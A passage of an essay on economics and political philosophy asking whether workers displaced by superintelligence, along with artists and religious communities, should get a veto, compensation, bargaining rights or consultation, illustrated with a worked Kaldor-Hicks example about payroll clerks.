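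Suppose AI saves each of 96 customers $3,000 a year and costs each of four payroll clerks a $50,000 salary. The customers gain $288,000 and the clerks lose $200,000, so this is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement even if the clerks get no compensation. Taxing each customer $2,200 and giving the money to the clerks would make it a Pareto improvement.

| | Each of 96 customers | Each of 4 clerks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
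| No compensation | +$3,000 | −$50,000 | +$88,000 |
| Customers pay $2,200 each | +$800 | +$2,800 | +$88,000 |

Neither of the voting rules considered so far would get the clerks compensated. They lose a head count by 96 to 4, and they still lose by 288 to 200 under the proportionality principle, which gives people voting power in proportion to their stakes. If the clerks had a right of separate assent, they would agree only if the customers actually compensated them.

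Kaldor thought economists could say whether compensation was possible, but that whether to pay it was a political question. Hicks hoped that over many such changes, nearly everyone would end up better off even without compensation. That is plausible for a young clerk who loses one job and then enjoys decades of cheaper goods, but less so for a clerk of 60. It fails if superintelligence leaves no other jobs in which to make up the loss.

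The result of the test also depends on how much compensation the clerks would accept. If each would need $60,000 a year to be as well off as before, because they also lose work they value, the customers could still afford to pay it. If each would need more than $72,000 ($288,000 divided by four), the customers couldn't, and the change would no longer be even a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. Society A also fails the test if gains and losses can be traded one for one, because its workers lose more than its customers gain.

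### Objections to a separate veto

The most familiar objection is that earlier innovators never asked the workers they displaced for separate consent. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers around 1820 and fewer than 50,000 by 1850, as power looms replaced them. Parliament repeatedly refused the weavers a minimum wage. If the weavers could have vetoed the power loom, millions of poor families would have paid more for clothes.

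This history is a good argument against letting the weavers stop the looms, but it does little to justify leaving them destitute. Cheap cloth would have been worth having even if part of the savings had gone to them. Superintelligence may also break the pattern that made past disruption bearable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment continued and real wages rose after earlier waves of technology because human abilities are so general. A machine that exceeded people at nearly everything would remove that advantage.

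A second difficulty is that nobody can list the displaced workers in advance. Officials could instead list exposed occupations and ask the workers in them to agree. Not knowing who will lose can help if the government asks early. Suppose the list covers 40 workers and AI will eventually displace four of them. If the government asks after everyone knows which four, the other 36 can outvote them. If it asks beforehand, each of the 40 has a one-in-ten chance of losing $50,000 a year and a nine-in-ten chance of saving $3,000, for an average loss of $2,300, so all 40 have a reason to insist on compensation for whoever loses. The list would still omit teenagers who would have entered those occupations, though a panel could include some of them.

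Vetoes also give people a reason to hold out for more, as the Turkish Cypriot representatives did. Holdouts would be a much worse problem if each of the four clerks had her own veto than if they shared one. Each could demand her $50,000 salary plus the entire $88,000 surplus, and the four demands would total $552,000, far more than the customers gain. A majority vote among the clerks, a deadline and an arbitrator would each reduce the problem. But once an arbitrator can impose a settlement, the clerks no longer have a veto, only a right to fair terms.

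Patients and consumers could also claim a right to agree separately. A woman whose illness only superintelligence might cure suffers a severe loss if the prohibition continues, belongs to a small group, and cannot be compensated with money. The difference between imposing a loss and withholding a benefit favors the clerks, but not by enough to give 40 of them the power to let 40 patients die. If both groups had vetoes, whichever law was already in force would remain.

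### Compensation, bargaining and consultation

If a veto is too strong, the government could promise to compensate the losers instead. In 1962, Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and income support to workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Workers generally had to show that trade had contributed to their job loss, and the government's authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022. Proving the cause of a job loss would be harder with AI, as Mamo's remark suggests. It would be simpler to support everyone who loses a job or cannot find a first one, whatever the reason. That would cost more, but it would include the graduate with 50 unanswered applications. However, a later Congress could cancel the payments, leaving her with no share of the Kaldor-Hicks gains.

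Workers can enforce bargaining rights themselves. They can also use them to ask for things other than money, such as training or a slower introduction of the technology. Dockworkers and screenwriters used these rights well. But only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belonged to a union in 2024, so most payroll clerks would first need someone to bargain for them.

Consultation is the cheapest option and the easiest to ignore. It can still improve a decision, because clerks know which parts of payroll go wrong and how a sudden change would affect them. But consultation alone would give the clerks in the example a hearing without replacing their lost salaries.

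The German social plan seems a better model than either a veto or a promise. The employer can go ahead, but a committee on which workers have equal representation can require it to pay compensation. A national body could do the same for superintelligence, with seats for exposed occupations and for young people trying to enter them. It would set the compensation before the prohibition ended, and AI companies would have to set the money aside before deploying the system. Displaced workers such as clerks would then be compensated for losing their livelihoods, but they could not block a system that might cure other people's diseases.

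This arrangement would have to keep working after superintelligence is built. A fund is safe only while somebody can make the companies pay, and workers who can no longer strike would depend on courts and elections for that. If the public doubted that either would still control the companies, it would have good reason to refuse to end the prohibition at all.

### Artists and religious communities

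Artists meet several of the premises. They are fairly easy to identify, because their names are on their work, and some have already lost income. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online labor platform, where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Artists can also object that AI companies trained their replacements on the artists' own work. Compared with a baker's loss of customers, theirs is a much clearer case of others imposing a loss for their own benefit.

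But that complaint supports a right over the artist's own work, voice or face. An illustrator could use that right to refuse a license or demand payment, but it would not give illustrators as a group a veto over AI trained on other things. Actors already have rights of this kind. For example, SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contracts for advertisements set detailed rules for informed consent and payment when advertisers use AI. An illustrator who loses work to a system trained entirely on licensed pictures would, like the clerks, have a claim to compensation.

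The premise about money is easiest to accept for religious communities, because someone who believes that building superintelligence is a sin will not feel better after a payment. But believers disagree about AI even within the same church, and a technology can deeply offend someone without taking away their livelihood or preventing them from practicing their faith. If offense were enough for a veto, a community that considered vaccines or blood transfusions sinful could deny them to everyone else.

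Governments usually respond to such beliefs with exemptions. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents in Wisconsin take their children out of school after the eighth grade, while the state's attendance law still applied to everyone else. A similar exemption could protect a believer who refuses to use AI at work, or a village that wants human teachers and doctors. It could not protect them from the danger of superintelligence built elsewhere, but their neighbors would face that danger too, regardless of belief.
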